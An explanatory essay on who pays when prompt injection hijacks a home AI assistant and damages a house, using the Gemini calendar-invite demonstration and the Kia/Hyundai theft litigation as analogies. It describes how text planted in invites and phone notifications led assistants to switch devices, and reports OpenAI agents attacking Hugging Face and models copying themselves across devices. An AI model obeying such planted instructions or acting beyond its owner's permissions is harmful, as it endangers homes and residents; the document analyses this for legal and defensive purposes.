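# Who pays when a hijacked AI assistant damages a home

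## How a home assistant is hijacked and who stands behind it

An AI assistant, such as Google's Gemini, is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and, where its owner allows it, acts on them. It uses a large language model, a system that a company has trained on vast amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of any text it receives. Many owners connect an assistant to their email and calendar so that they can ask about their plans for the week. Some also connect it to their home's lights, heating, shutters and door locks.

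A stranger can control the heating through an assistant connected to both the heating and its owner's email or calendar, though neither connection alone would allow it. The stranger can put text in front of the assistant by sending an email or a meeting invitation. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for planting instructions in content an assistant reads, so that it treats them as commands. An assistant is hijacked when it carries out a stranger's instructions with the access its owner gave it. If the house floods as a result, the cost could fall on the companies whose products took part, the stranger, the owner or the insurers.

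### How text turns into action

A language model receives its input as one continuous text. When an owner asks about the week's appointments, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the owner's question, and the calendar entries it has just fetched, and the model responds to the whole text. Developers mark where each part came from and train the model to give the owner's words priority. This training makes the model likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it, so the model may still follow a calendar entry that reads like an order. Conventional software rarely has this problem because its programmers decide in advance which input counts as a command. An ordinary calendar program only displays an entry, however it is worded.

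The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) that these systems "have no ability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data", and he sees no way to block prompt injection attacks as a class. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent (an assistant that carries out whole tasks by itself), has this weakness because it handles emails and shared documents in the same context as its owner's direct commands. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad*, researchers at Zenity Labs used a manipulated document to take it over completely. The usual advice, given by Krebs on Security (2026), is to isolate an agent so that its operator controls who and what can communicate with it. An assistant that reads its owner's incoming mail can hardly meet that standard, since anyone can send mail.

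A hijacked model can damage a home because developers give it tools to control devices. The model can output a short structured request that names a device and an action, and other software carries the request out. That software may check whether the assistant has permission to control the device, but the owner granted that permission on the day of installation, so a stranger who hijacks the assistant needs no password.

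The permission also limits the damage. In Home Assistant, an open-source program for running a home, a model can read and control only the devices that the owner has exposed to the built-in voice and text assistant. Home Assistant tells developers that the model cannot perform administrative tasks. But Windley (2026), in *Childproofing the Control Plane*, concluded that an owner who links OpenClaw to Home Assistant hands over "dynamic authority" over the lights, the heating and the door locks. Windley sees the appeal of an agent, which can take routines and the time of day into account. Fixed rules multiply into exceptions because sensors catch only fragments of what the residents are doing. However, a fixed rule that lowers the heating at eleven each night does not depend on the owner's mail, so nobody can change it by writing to the owner.

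### The Gemini demonstration

The best evidence that this works on a real product is *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), by Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security firm SafeBreach. They demonstrated fourteen attacks on Gemini-powered assistants, three of them against devices in a home. Wired reported in *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) that the lights in a Tel Aviv apartment went out, the shutters over four windows rolled up and the boiler came on, all without a request from the residents.

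The researchers sent a calendar invitation containing instructions. When someone then asked Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar, and the devices moved a little later in the conversation. Google had anticipated part of the problem and divided the assistant into components, with separate ones for the calendar and the home, that only the central model could start. But the central model still received whatever the calendar component returned, including the planted text. Nassi and colleagues ran the whole experiment on their own accounts in a controlled setting. They estimated that an attacker would need a laptop, ordinary computing skills, less than a day and the victim's email address.

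To rate the risks, the researchers adapted ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. For each attack, they combined its likelihood with the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy). They rated opening the windows as critical, and switching on the boiler or the lights as high. They report that 73% of the threats were high or above, although their list shows ten out of fourteen, which is 71%.

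The grades need some explanation before they are used to assess damage. The windows received the top grade for privacy because someone outside could photograph a resident. The researchers rated burglary one step less severe, and if the assistant opened only shutters, as Wired describes, a burglar would still have faced closed glass. They put the financial harm from the boiler at under $100, the cost of heat that an absent owner might not notice for hours or days. That seems fair for a boiler that is turned on, but an assistant that can turn a boiler on can usually turn it off too, which could cost the owner far more in a hard frost. A loss of $10,000 or more, the top financial band on the researchers' scale, would raise the boiler's grade from high to critical if the likelihood stayed the same.

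Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and presented them that August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. In between, Google added classifiers that look for planted instructions and tightened its handling of web links. It also began asking users to confirm sensitive actions, which include controlling devices, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025). Google asked the researchers to print a statement in which it called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video.

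Google's more substantial objection came from Andy Wen, a security director there, who told Wired that the researchers had changed the default settings on who may add an invitation to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the fourteen attacks had worked through email subjects or document titles instead. That is true, but all three attacks on home devices in the paper came through the calendar, so the reply does not fully answer the objection. The settings would matter to a court because a company's responsibility may depend on whether an owner with ordinary settings was exposed.

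Nassi and colleagues estimated, without testing, that a full set of defences would lower the risk to medium for the windows and to low for the boiler and lights, because an attacker would then need serious AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. Yair soon found a way around the newer protections. According to SecurityWeek, SafeBreach reported it to Google in August 2025, Google patched it in mid-November, and the details came out in June 2026. The planted text arrived in phone notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. As Jungco (2026) explains in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, Gemini could treat a user's yes to a harmless question as consent to a hidden action, such as controlling smart-home devices. Yair is an expert, so the episode does not refute the estimate about expertise, but it shows that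 a confirmation step can fail, which matters to anyone arguing that one would have prevented a particular loss.

### Real incidents and court cases

By December 2026 there were no public reports of a hijacked assistant damaging a home, or of a lawsuit over such damage. Wen said in August 2025 that malicious hackers had not exploited the calendar flaws and that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". SafeBreach found no sign that anyone had used the notification attack outside its own tests.

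The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than it seems that hijacked assistants haven't damaged homes. To a plumber or an insurance adjuster, a pipe that froze because of a hijacked assistant looks like any other frozen pipe. The thermostat's log may well show a normal command from the owner's own account. Unless somebody checks the assistant's history and the old calendar entries, the incident is recorded as a heating failure.

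Litigants have also used prompt injection, hiding text in their court filings to sway any AI system that might review them. The OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) reports that a Connecticut court sanctioned a plaintiff for this, even though the court does not use AI. A Brazilian labour court had ruled on sanctions for prompt injection in May 2026, and the law firm Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* treats that ruling as a precedent. Neither case involved a claim for damage.

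The closest thing to a damage case involves an attack by agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A public interest law group sued in September 2026, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued in November, blaming a lack of safeguards, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Rulings in these cases could partly settle what an AI company owes to outsiders. They will be less relevant to hijacked assistants, because the agents were OpenAI's own and the suits do not concern a criminal stranger who took over a customer's assistant. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has warned that liability for autonomous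 AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### The five parties

Three of the parties supply technology. The model provider trains and supplies the AI model behind the assistant. The device maker produces the thermostat, lock, boiler control or appliance. The integration platform is the software or service that connects the assistant to the devices and decides which commands pass. The other two parties are the attacker, who planted the instructions, and the owner, who chose the products and granted the permissions. Insurers become involved only afterwards, as payers.

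One company can fill several of these roles. In the Tel Aviv apartment, Google supplied the model, the assistant, the Google Home service that passed the commands on, and the calendar through which the invitation arrived. Google also sells Nest thermostats, so in some homes it fills all three technical roles and a victim has only one company to pursue. Google set limits early on what the assistant could control. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, quoted Google's notice that home controls are "for convenience only" and that Gemini could not perform some actions on locks, gates, cameras and garage doors. Climate control was permitted. These limits make sense as protection against burglary, but much less sense in a cold winter, when the pipes may freeze and burst without a working boiler.

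At the other extreme, a role may have no single person or company behind it. Paulus Schoutsen started the Home Assistant platform in 2013 with a few lines of code to control light bulbs, and "thousands of mostly volunteer contributors" have since built it up, according to the Open Home Foundation. The foundation, a Swiss non-profit, has governed the project since 2024. Its factsheet counts more than 2.28 million households as users and over 20,000 contributors, and says it pays some staff with money from commercial partners' sales of licensed products. The model comes from a separate source. Owners can connect one from Google or OpenAI, or use Ollama, a program that runs models on their own computer, according to Home Assistant's *LLM*. If they add OpenClaw, the assistant program comes from another open-source project. A neighbour who wanted to sue the platform over a water-damaged ceiling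 would therefore find a Swiss foundation and many volunteers behind it.

Volunteers also write some of the safety features. The developer of *Mesa-core*, a software library announced on the Home Assistant forum, complains that an agent can't tell which devices are safe to control and will "happily unlock a door" if the text prompts it to. The library marks each action on each device as allowed, refused, or needing the user's approval. In the developer's own trial, a connector with the library blocked every action on off-limits devices, while connectors without it blocked 10 to 16%. Nobody independent has confirmed those figures, so they are weak evidence. Still, the library shows that a check could sit between the model and the device, where it works even if planted text has already misled the model.

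Device makers have a comparable choice, because they can build a thermostat to reject dangerous settings, whoever sends them. Their devices also have security problems that don't depend on anyone's assistant. *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026) reported that small AI models may be able to copy themselves across poorly secured gadgets within months.

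### An invented case

The following case is invented. A homeowner is away in January, and a stranger sends them a meeting invitation containing hidden instructions. When the owner asks the assistant about the coming week, it reads the invitation, follows the instructions and switches off the heating at home. The pipes freeze and burst. The water does $80,000 of damage to the owner's home and $20,000 to the neighbour's.

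Three separate companies supplied the model, the platform and the thermostat. The thermostat had no minimum temperature that a remote command couldn't override. The platform passed the command on without asking the owner to confirm it. The owner had ignored an update. The police never found the attacker.

The owner and each of the companies could have done something that might have prevented the loss, and each can blame the others. An ignored update counts against the owner only if it would have closed the gap the attacker used. Google fixed the notification flaw on its own servers, for example, so users had nothing to install. A thermostat update is more likely to depend on the owner than a fix to a model in the cloud is. The neighbour's position is simpler, because they bought none of the products and granted none of the permissions.

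### Negligence, product liability and insurance

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States it is mostly state law developed by judges case by case, while each European Union member state has its own rules on fault. A victim generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person or company would have done, and thereby caused the damage. The neighbour might argue that a careful platform would have asked for confirmation before shutting down a house's heating in January. The platform would probably answer that a criminal did this. A court may treat a later act, typically a crime, as ending an earlier party's responsibility, which lawyers call a superseding cause. The platform could also argue that the owner was partly to blame for ignoring the update. Under comparative fault, a victim's own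 share of the blame reduces the compensation, so an owner found one-quarter to blame would receive $60,000 on an $80,000 claim. Where several parties are liable, some legal systems apply joint and several liability, which lets the neighbour collect the whole $20,000 from any one of them. A party that pays more than its share can then claim contribution from the others, but a claim against an attacker whom nobody can find is worth nothing, so somebody else has to pay the attacker's share.

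Under product liability, which is in principle strict, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, whether or not the maker was careless. The victim still has to prove a defect, which can be difficult. The thermostat in the invented case did exactly what its engineers intended, as did every other unit of the same type. If the missing minimum temperature is a flaw at all, it is a design defect, meaning a flaw in the design of the whole product line rather than in one faulty unit. The AI model and the platform are software, and courts developed these rules for things like cars and bottles. A victim therefore has to establish that software counts as a product before trying to prove a defect, which is easier in some places than in others.

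An insurance policy is a contract and can pay even if no one did anything wrong. Home insurance commonly combines property cover and liability cover. Property cover pays for damage to the customer's own home, so the owner would claim the $80,000 under it. Liability cover pays what the customer legally owes to other people, and usually also pays for a lawyer to dispute the claim. It covers the neighbour's $20,000 only if the owner is legally responsible for the flood. Otherwise, the neighbour has to claim on their own policy. Companies buy liability cover too, so a thermostat maker often has its own insurer. Any of these policies may contain a cyber exclusion, a clause by which the insurer refuses to pay for losses caused by a computer attack or malicious code. Lawyers could dispute whether a meeting invitation in plain English is malicious code. An insurer that pays acquires the right of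 subrogation, which lets it sue whoever caused the loss. The first serious lawsuit over a hijacked assistant may therefore come from the owner's insurer, trying to recover its $80,000.

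## Actual damage, and whether the attacker's crime excuses the companies

Car owners who sued over software that a hacker could have broken into, but hadn't, couldn't show actual damage, and they lost before any court decided whether the software was defective. If a burst pipe floods a home, an insurer that has paid for the repair can prove damage with the plumber's invoice. The companies can then argue that a criminal caused the flood, which American courts sometimes accept as a complete defence. The best recent guide to when they do is the litigation over stolen Kias and Hyundais, parts of which were still under way in autumn 2026.

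### Hackable cars that nobody hacked

In March 2015, drivers sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors in a California federal court (*Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp.*). The small computers that run a modern car's brakes, steering and engine exchange messages over an internal network. The drivers alleged that the network didn't check who had sent a message, so anyone who gained access to it could control the brakes. An AI assistant that can't reliably tell its owner's words from a stranger's has a similar weakness. Researchers had taken control of cars this way in tests, but nobody had done it to the plaintiffs' cars.

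Judge William Orrick dismissed the case that November because the drivers lacked standing, which in a US federal court requires a concrete injury that has happened or is about to. The risk of a future hack did not qualify because it depended on what unknown criminals might do. The drivers also argued that they had overpaid, since they would have paid less for a car they knew to be insecure. Orrick ruled that when a product has worked properly, its buyer needs more than a bare claim of overpayment. A recall or a fall in resale prices might have helped their case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal in December 2017.

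The plaintiffs in *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* started with far better evidence of danger. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, working from Miller's house, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a Wired reporter drove it along a highway near St. Louis. They ran the wipers and the radio, then cut the transmission. Fiat Chrysler (FCA) recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners sued FCA and Harman, the maker of the entertainment system the researchers had used to get in.

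These owners had a recall and a famous demonstration, but nobody had hacked their own vehicles. A federal court in Illinois let the overpayment claim go ahead for years, and in 2018 it allowed owners in three states to sue as a group. It dismissed the case in 2020, and the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for that region, upheld the dismissal in 2022. By then the companies had disputed the injury as a matter of fact, so the owners needed evidence that they had paid too much, but they had pointed only to the allegations in their complaint. The defeat was narrower than the one in *Cahen*. The Seventh Circuit did not rule that overpaying for an insecure product can never count as an injury, so owners with good price data might get further.

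Someone who had connected Gemini to a boiler and sued in August 2025, after reading about the Tel Aviv apartment, would have been in roughly the same position as the Jeep owners. The attack would have been convincingly demonstrated on somebody else's equipment, and a fix would already have been in place. State courts set their own standing rules, and some are more generous than the federal rules, but large class actions usually end up in federal court.

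### Why a burst pipe is different

An owner who has standing but has lost only money faces the economic loss rule. This rule bars a buyer from using tort law (negligence and product liability, rather than contract) to recover a purely financial loss from a defective product. Financial loss includes the product's lower resale value and the cost of repairing or replacing it. The US Supreme Court adopted the rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which faulty turbines on supertankers had damaged only themselves. The companies that had chartered the ships could not recover in tort for the repairs or the lost income. Most states have some version of the rule, with varying exceptions. The reasoning is that buyers can bargain over how well a product works and pay less for a limited warranty. Hardly anyone bargains over damage to other property,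 such as a floor ruined because of a thermostat.

The rule does not cover injury to people or damage to other property. If the attack in the invented case had ruined only the thermostat, the owner would have had a warranty claim worth perhaps a few hundred dollars. The pipes, floors and ceilings are other property, so the owner can claim the $80,000 in tort, and the neighbour can claim the $20,000. Standing is not a problem either, because the water damage has already happened.

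Whether there is a case at all may therefore depend on whether the attacker turns the boiler on or off, even though the flaw in the assistant is the same. Running the boiler for days in an empty house only adds to the fuel bill, which a court would probably treat as a purely financial loss. Switching it off in a hard frost can burst the pipes and flood the house, which is physical damage.

If a builder sells a new house with the smart heating already installed, the thermostat's maker can argue that the "product" is the entire house, so the only damage is to the product itself. Florida's Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *Casa Clara Condominium Association v. Charley Toppino & Sons* (1993), where bad concrete was cracking the walls of homes. California's Supreme Court ruled differently in *Jimenez v. Superior Court* (2002) and let homeowners recover from the makers of defective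 windows for damage to other parts of the house. This problem doesn't arise for an owner who bought the thermostat separately, or for the neighbour in either case.

The owner of a flooded home has actual damage, unlike the drivers in *Cahen*, who could only describe a flaw. But the owner still has to connect the damage to the invitation, and may lack the proof to do so.

### What the owner can claim from the attacker

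The attacker is the most obviously liable party. Deliberately damaging someone's house is an intentional tort, and the owner could claim the full $80,000, possibly with punitive damages. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets some victims sue. It covers people who intentionally damage a computer without authorization by knowingly transmitting information or a command, which seems to describe sending a poisoned meeting invitation fairly well.

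The Act covers the flood less well. It defines damage in terms of data and computer systems, and loss mainly as the cost of responding to an attack and restoring the system. A court might let the owner recover the cost of examining and resetting the assistant but not the cost of repairing the floor, which the owner would have to claim under state tort law. The Act does not help the owner against the companies either, because it bars lawsuits over the negligent design of hardware, software or firmware.

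A claim against the attacker rarely produces money. The owner has to identify the attacker first, and someone who needs only a laptop and an email address can work from a country whose courts won't help. Attackers the police catch may have no money, and liability insurance generally excludes harm that the insured person caused on purpose. A criminal court can order a convicted attacker to pay restitution, but the attacker may be unable to pay that too. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that federal offenders owed $110 billion in restitution and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible. In the invented case the police never found anyone, so the owner has a valid claim but no identified attacker to sue.

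### When a crime ends a company's responsibility

A company sued in the attacker's place will usually argue that the crime was a superseding cause. Judges in each state make the rules on this. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises those rules in volumes called Restatements, which judges often adopt but don't have to follow.

Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant whose carelessness merely gave a criminal an opportunity is not responsible for the harm the crime causes. The exception is a defendant who realised, or should have realised, that such an opportunity might arise and that somebody might take it. Under section 449, the crime does not excuse the defendant if the danger of that crime is one of the reasons the conduct was careless.

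The platform in the invented case shows why that makes sense. A confirmation step exists to stop commands the owner never gave. If the platform was careless to leave it out, that was because a stranger might send such a command, so it would be odd to excuse the platform because a stranger did.

The Restatement (Third) reaches a similar result in fewer words. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. Section 34 limits how far the responsibility extends when an independent act also helped to cause the harm: the defendant answers only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. A thermostat with no minimum temperature creates a risk of frozen pipes. If the same attacker had also unlocked the front door and a burglar had taken the television, the thermostat's maker would owe nothing for the television.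 (The European Union's new product liability directive is blunter, since a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability where a defect also contributed.)

All this assumes that the company owed the victim a duty of care. The distinction between duty and foreseeability has large practical effects because judges decide whether a duty exists, while foreseeability normally goes to a jury. If the judge finds that the company owed no duty, the claim ends without reaching a jury.

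### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

For years, Kia and Hyundai sold most of their cars in the United States without an engine immobilizer, an electronic lock that stops a car from starting without the right key. According to the allegations in the Sixth Circuit's *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc* (2025), an immobilizer costs about $170 per vehicle, and by 2015 96% of other cars had one, compared with 26% of Kias and Hyundais. The ignition assembly also broke apart easily, so a thief could start the car with a USB cord in under 90 seconds. The companies knew immobilizers were useful, since they had praised them in their own regulatory filings. They also fitted them as standard to the same models in Canada, according to Santiago (2026), in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*.

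In late 2020, teenagers calling themselves the Kia Boyz began posting videos that showed how to steal the cars. Thefts in Milwaukee rose nearly eightfold between 2020 and 2021, and the thefts spread across the country. Owners, insurers and cities sued, and most of their cases went to one federal judge in California, James Selna.

The insurers' claim is the closest to what a home insurer would bring over a burst pipe. Several hundred insurers sued in their customers' place, through subrogation, to recover more than $1 billion in payments for stolen and damaged cars. The carmakers objected that the insurers had collected premiums for exactly this risk. Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia Must Face Insurers' Lawsuits over Vehicle Thefts* (2023) reported that Selna rejected the objection in November 2023. He found that the complaint gave enough support to the idea that theft was a "predictable consequence"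 of selling 14.3 million cars without anti-theft devices, and he placed the fault "almost entirely on the defendants".

A thermostat maker would surely raise the same objection about premiums, so a home insurer will want to cite this ruling. It should do so carefully, because Selna had to assume at that stage that the complaint's facts were true. He also relied on an allegation that the carmakers had broken federal rules on theft protection, and no comparable rule requires a thermostat maker to build in a minimum temperature.

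The insurers then spent two years on whether the court had jurisdiction over the South Korean parent companies. In July 2024, the court ruled that it did not and dismissed them (Mandato, *Hyundai, Kia Parent Cos. Escape MDL Over Car-Theft Wave*, 2024). The parents' American subsidiaries had taken ownership of the cars in Korea and handled the imports. The insurers' lawyer told the appeals court that the Korean companies had decided to design these cars only for the American market (Bloomberg Law, *Insurers Demand Inclusion of Kia, Hyundai Parents in Theft Suits*, 2025).

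On 14 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived the claims. As Santiago reported, the judges cited shipping records that named the parent companies as shippers, with more than 70% of Hyundai's US-bound shipments and about 77% of Kia's passing through California ports. They also relied on the decision to leave immobilizers out of the American versions, and returned the remaining part of the jurisdiction test to the lower court. Roughly 200 insurers are still seeking more than $1 billion, according to *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026). Many smart thermostats also come from abroad, and an owner whose device has a foreign maker could face the same dispute over jurisdiction before a court considers the damage.

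### Does foreseeing a crime create a duty?

Seventeen municipalities, including Milwaukee, Cleveland and New York City, sued over what the thefts had cost them in police work, accidents and damaged property. They had not bought the cars, so they claimed negligence and public nuisance rather than product liability. Selna also let almost all of their claims go ahead in November 2023. The carmakers appealed, arguing that foreseeing a stranger's crime does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. That point matters to any business whose products criminals misuse.

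*Brief of Amici Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2024), filed in support of the carmakers, gives the fullest version of this argument. Traditionally, nobody has a duty to control a third person's conduct unless they have a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim, such as that between parent and child or hospital and patient. Ohio's courts apply this rule even when the defendant could easily have averted the danger. The Chamber argued that without the rule, a business would in effect insure an unlimited group of victims against crimes by people it cannot control, and could never predict what it might owe.

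Its examples are well chosen. Ohio's Supreme Court held that a supermarket had no duty to warn customers about crime in the area next door, despite nine purse-snatchings in four years. An AI company would find a New York case especially useful. The court held that Apple had no duty to protect its customers by suspending scammers' accounts, even after Apple learned what the scammers were doing.

The cities replied that they were asking the carmakers to take reasonable care in making the cars, before any thief was involved, and not to control thieves. The Ninth Circuit accepted this argument for Wisconsin and Ohio in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* on 20 June 2025. In Wisconsin, everybody owes ordinary care to anyone they might foreseeably harm, and the lack of a special relationship only removes a heightened duty. For Ohio, the judges relied on a 2002 decision in which the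 state's Supreme Court let Cincinnati sue gun manufacturers for their own negligence in making and distributing guns.

For a claim about a product's design, the cities' reply seems the better argument. Most of the Chamber's examples concern someone who failed to protect a victim from a wrongdoer, whereas the complaint about the cars was that the companies had made them badly. The same distinction appears in the Apple case. A claim that Google should have closed the attacker's account would closely resemble that case, but a claim that Google built an assistant that follows orders in a stranger's invitation is about Google's own product.

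New York might still disagree. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) its highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that gun makers owed no duty to the relatives of people killed with handguns, because there were too many possible plaintiffs and the chain from factory to shooting was too long. The Ninth Circuit was unsure whether that reasoning extended to cars, so in a separate published order under the same name, *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), it asked the New York court whether the carmakers had owed the state's municipalities reasonable care in designing, making and distributing their vehicles. It noted one large difference from *Hamilton*, where nobody had claimed that the guns were defective.

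The New York Court of Appeals agreed on 16 September 2025 to answer the question (*City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc*, 2025). The Ninth Circuit had by then refused the carmakers a rehearing (Curley, 2025, *Hyundai, Kia Can't Get Rehearing On Cities' Car Theft MDL*). But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026, less than six weeks after the Chamber filed a brief in the New York court. The settlement seems to have come before any answer, which leaves the biggest question in the litigation open in one of the country's most important commercial states.

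One Ninth Circuit judge, Bridget Bade, would have dismissed the negligence claims for a different reason. A federal safety standard deliberately lets carmakers choose how to prevent theft, and in Bade's view a state court cannot take that choice away by requiring immobilizers. Makers of home assistants cannot use this defense because they have no such federal standard, but they could if Congress wrote a similar rule for them.

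### The crash victims

The neighbour in the invented case has more in common with Donald Strench and Matthew Moshi. They were in other cars when thieves aged 16 and 15, driving a stolen Hyundai and a stolen Kia, crashed into them. Strench was severely injured and Moshi died. Moshi's estate and Strench sued the carmakers under Ohio's product liability statute.

The trial court dismissed both cases by extending Ohio's key-in-the-car decisions to manufacturers. In those decisions, from 1964 and 1985, the Ohio Supreme Court held that a car owner who leaves the key in the ignition is not responsible when a thief takes the car and hits someone.

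On 16 September 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states, disagreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned mainly that foreseeability depends on who the defendant is. An ordinary owner cannot know how often stolen cars crash, but a manufacturer must be an expert in its own product, and reducing such crashes had been a stated purpose of the federal theft standard since 1968. The agency behind the standard had cited evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars were in accidents. Quoting section 449, the majority held that crashes of this kind may well be among the hazards that make a car's design defective, in which case the theft would not break the chain of causation.

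Kia and Hyundai had argued that the video craze was unprecedented and therefore unforeseeable. The court rejected this argument because the videos appeared years after the companies built the cars, so they had no bearing on what the companies should have known at the time, and because a defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. The court let the victims pursue their claims of design defect and inadequate warning, but not their claim of a manufacturing defect, because every car had been built exactly as the companies intended.

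Judge Eric Murphy, dissenting, read the key-in-the-car decisions as resting on policy rather than on what an owner could foresee. In a 1985 case, the plaintiff had shown Ohio's Supreme Court government statistics on how often car thieves crash, and the court still refused to hold owners liable for the crashes. Murphy thought a federal court should not expand Ohio law before Ohio's own judges did. The majority replied that the key-in-the-car decisions were simple negligence cases about a single car, whose owner could not be expected to know national crash statistics. Ohio's product liability statute, it said, holds manufacturers to a different standard. It added that the old fear of making a careless party pay for everything had faded, because Ohio now lets courts divide damages in injury cases and assign the thief a share. Ohio's Supreme Court could still side with Murphy in a later case.

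### What the carmakers have paid

The main settlements came before any jury had decided these claims, and the rulings all concern whether a lawsuit could go ahead. The carmakers settled with owners in 2023, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that $145 million deal in January 2026 (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*). Two objectors complained that it shortchanged owners whose cars had not been stolen. In *Cahen*, those owners would have lost outright, but here they at least got a free software upgrade. The carmakers' lawyers, in Quinn Emanuel's *Unanimous Ninth Circuit Win in “Kia Boyz” Class Action* (2026), value the whole package at over $275 million and stress that their clients admitted no liability.

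The upgrade did not work very well. In December 2025 the companies settled with 35 states and the District of Columbia for $9 million (Kelley Drye, *AGs Settle Two Car Manufacturer Multistates at the End of 2025*). They also promised a free hardware repair for all affected vehicles, which they estimate could cost more than $500 million (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025). The repair is a zinc sleeve that stops thieves from cracking open the ignition. At the announcement, officials introduced a man whose car thieves had stolen nine times, including seven after an earlier software fix (OPB, *Hyundai and Kia agree to repair millions of vehicles under a deal*, 2025).

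Kansas City settled with Hyundai and Kia in September 2026 and will put the proceeds into an existing violence prevention fund, according to Brooks's *Kansas City, Missouri, to use Hyundai, Kia settlement proceeds for violence prevention* (2026). The settlement is part of a broader nationwide agreement, and the city's share is undisclosed, according to further passages of that report quoted in *Kansas City Earns Kia Boyz Payout* (2026), a post on the blog Tony's Kansas City.

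### From stolen cars to hijacked assistants

The analogy is strongest on foreseeability. Nobody has reported a hijacked assistant damaging a home, but under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning a company would struggle to argue that it could not have expected the first case. A manufacturer has to keep up with research on its product's dangers, and researchers told Google in February 2025 that a calendar invitation could start a boiler. The companies would not need to have foreseen the exact damage, such as a pipe freezing in January.

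Dates will matter, though, because the Sixth Circuit looked at what the carmakers should have known when they built the cars. An engineer who designed a thermostat in 2015 had no reason to think about language models, and could testify to that. The model provider and the platform keep changing their software after the sale, so a court could judge them by what they knew much later, perhaps on the day before the flood.

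In one respect the homeowner has an easier case than the crash victims did. The thief in each crash committed two wrongs, first stealing the car and then driving it badly, and Murphy's objection concerned only the driving. The attacker in the invented case switched off the heating, and frost then caused the damage without any further wrongdoing. A confirmation step or a minimum temperature would have stopped the unwanted command.

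But a car comes from one manufacturer, while here three companies stood between the invitation and the boiler. Ohio law also requires "directness", meaning that not too many steps separate the defendant's conduct from the harm. The Sixth Circuit did not address that requirement because nobody had raised it, but the length of the chain was part of the reasoning in *Hamilton*. The model provider can argue that its model only produced a line of text, and that the platform and the thermostat could each have blocked it but instead passed it on and acted on it. The thermostat maker cannot make the same argument because no other company came between its device and the boiler.

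The analogy to the Kia cases is weakest on the remedy. An immobilizer was a cheap, finished part that nearly every competitor already used. If Schneier is right that nobody can block prompt injection as a class, model providers have no equivalent part to install. A minimum temperature in a thermostat is much closer to an immobilizer, because it works no matter who sends the command. A confirmation step on the platform falls in between, as the notification attack on Gemini showed. The Kia cases should therefore worry device makers most and model providers least, even though public attention to AI tends to focus more on model providers.

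An owner who ignored an update resembles a driver who left a key in the ignition, and Ohio's courts excuse that driver when a thief goes on to injure somebody. If they treated a flooded neighbour's claim the same way, the attacker's crime would excuse the owner, but the companies could still be liable. Not every state follows Ohio, and the rule would cover only the neighbour's claim against the owner. The companies could still use the ignored update to contest the owner's own $80,000 claim.

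The two situations also differ in scale. Car thefts leave police reports, and hundreds of insurers and 35 states got involved only after a national wave of thefts. A single flooded house doesn't put anyone under that kind of pressure to settle.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

A company that tries to blame the assistant, rather than the attacker, faces a statutory bar in California. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore could not argue that the model switched off the heating on its own, that no engineer chose or could have predicted this, and that the AI's independent act broke the chain of causation.

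The statute creates no new liability, so a victim still has to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can still raise other defences and offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. A platform sued in California over the burst pipe could therefore argue that an unforeseeable criminal was responsible, but not that the assistant was. The ban on blaming the AI would probably matter more in a case like California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, where the company's own agents carried out the attack.

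The statute also covers anyone who used the AI, so it applies to the homeowner. If the neighbour sued over the wet ceiling, the owner could blame the attacker, the platform or the thermostat, but could not argue in defence that the assistant had acted by itself.

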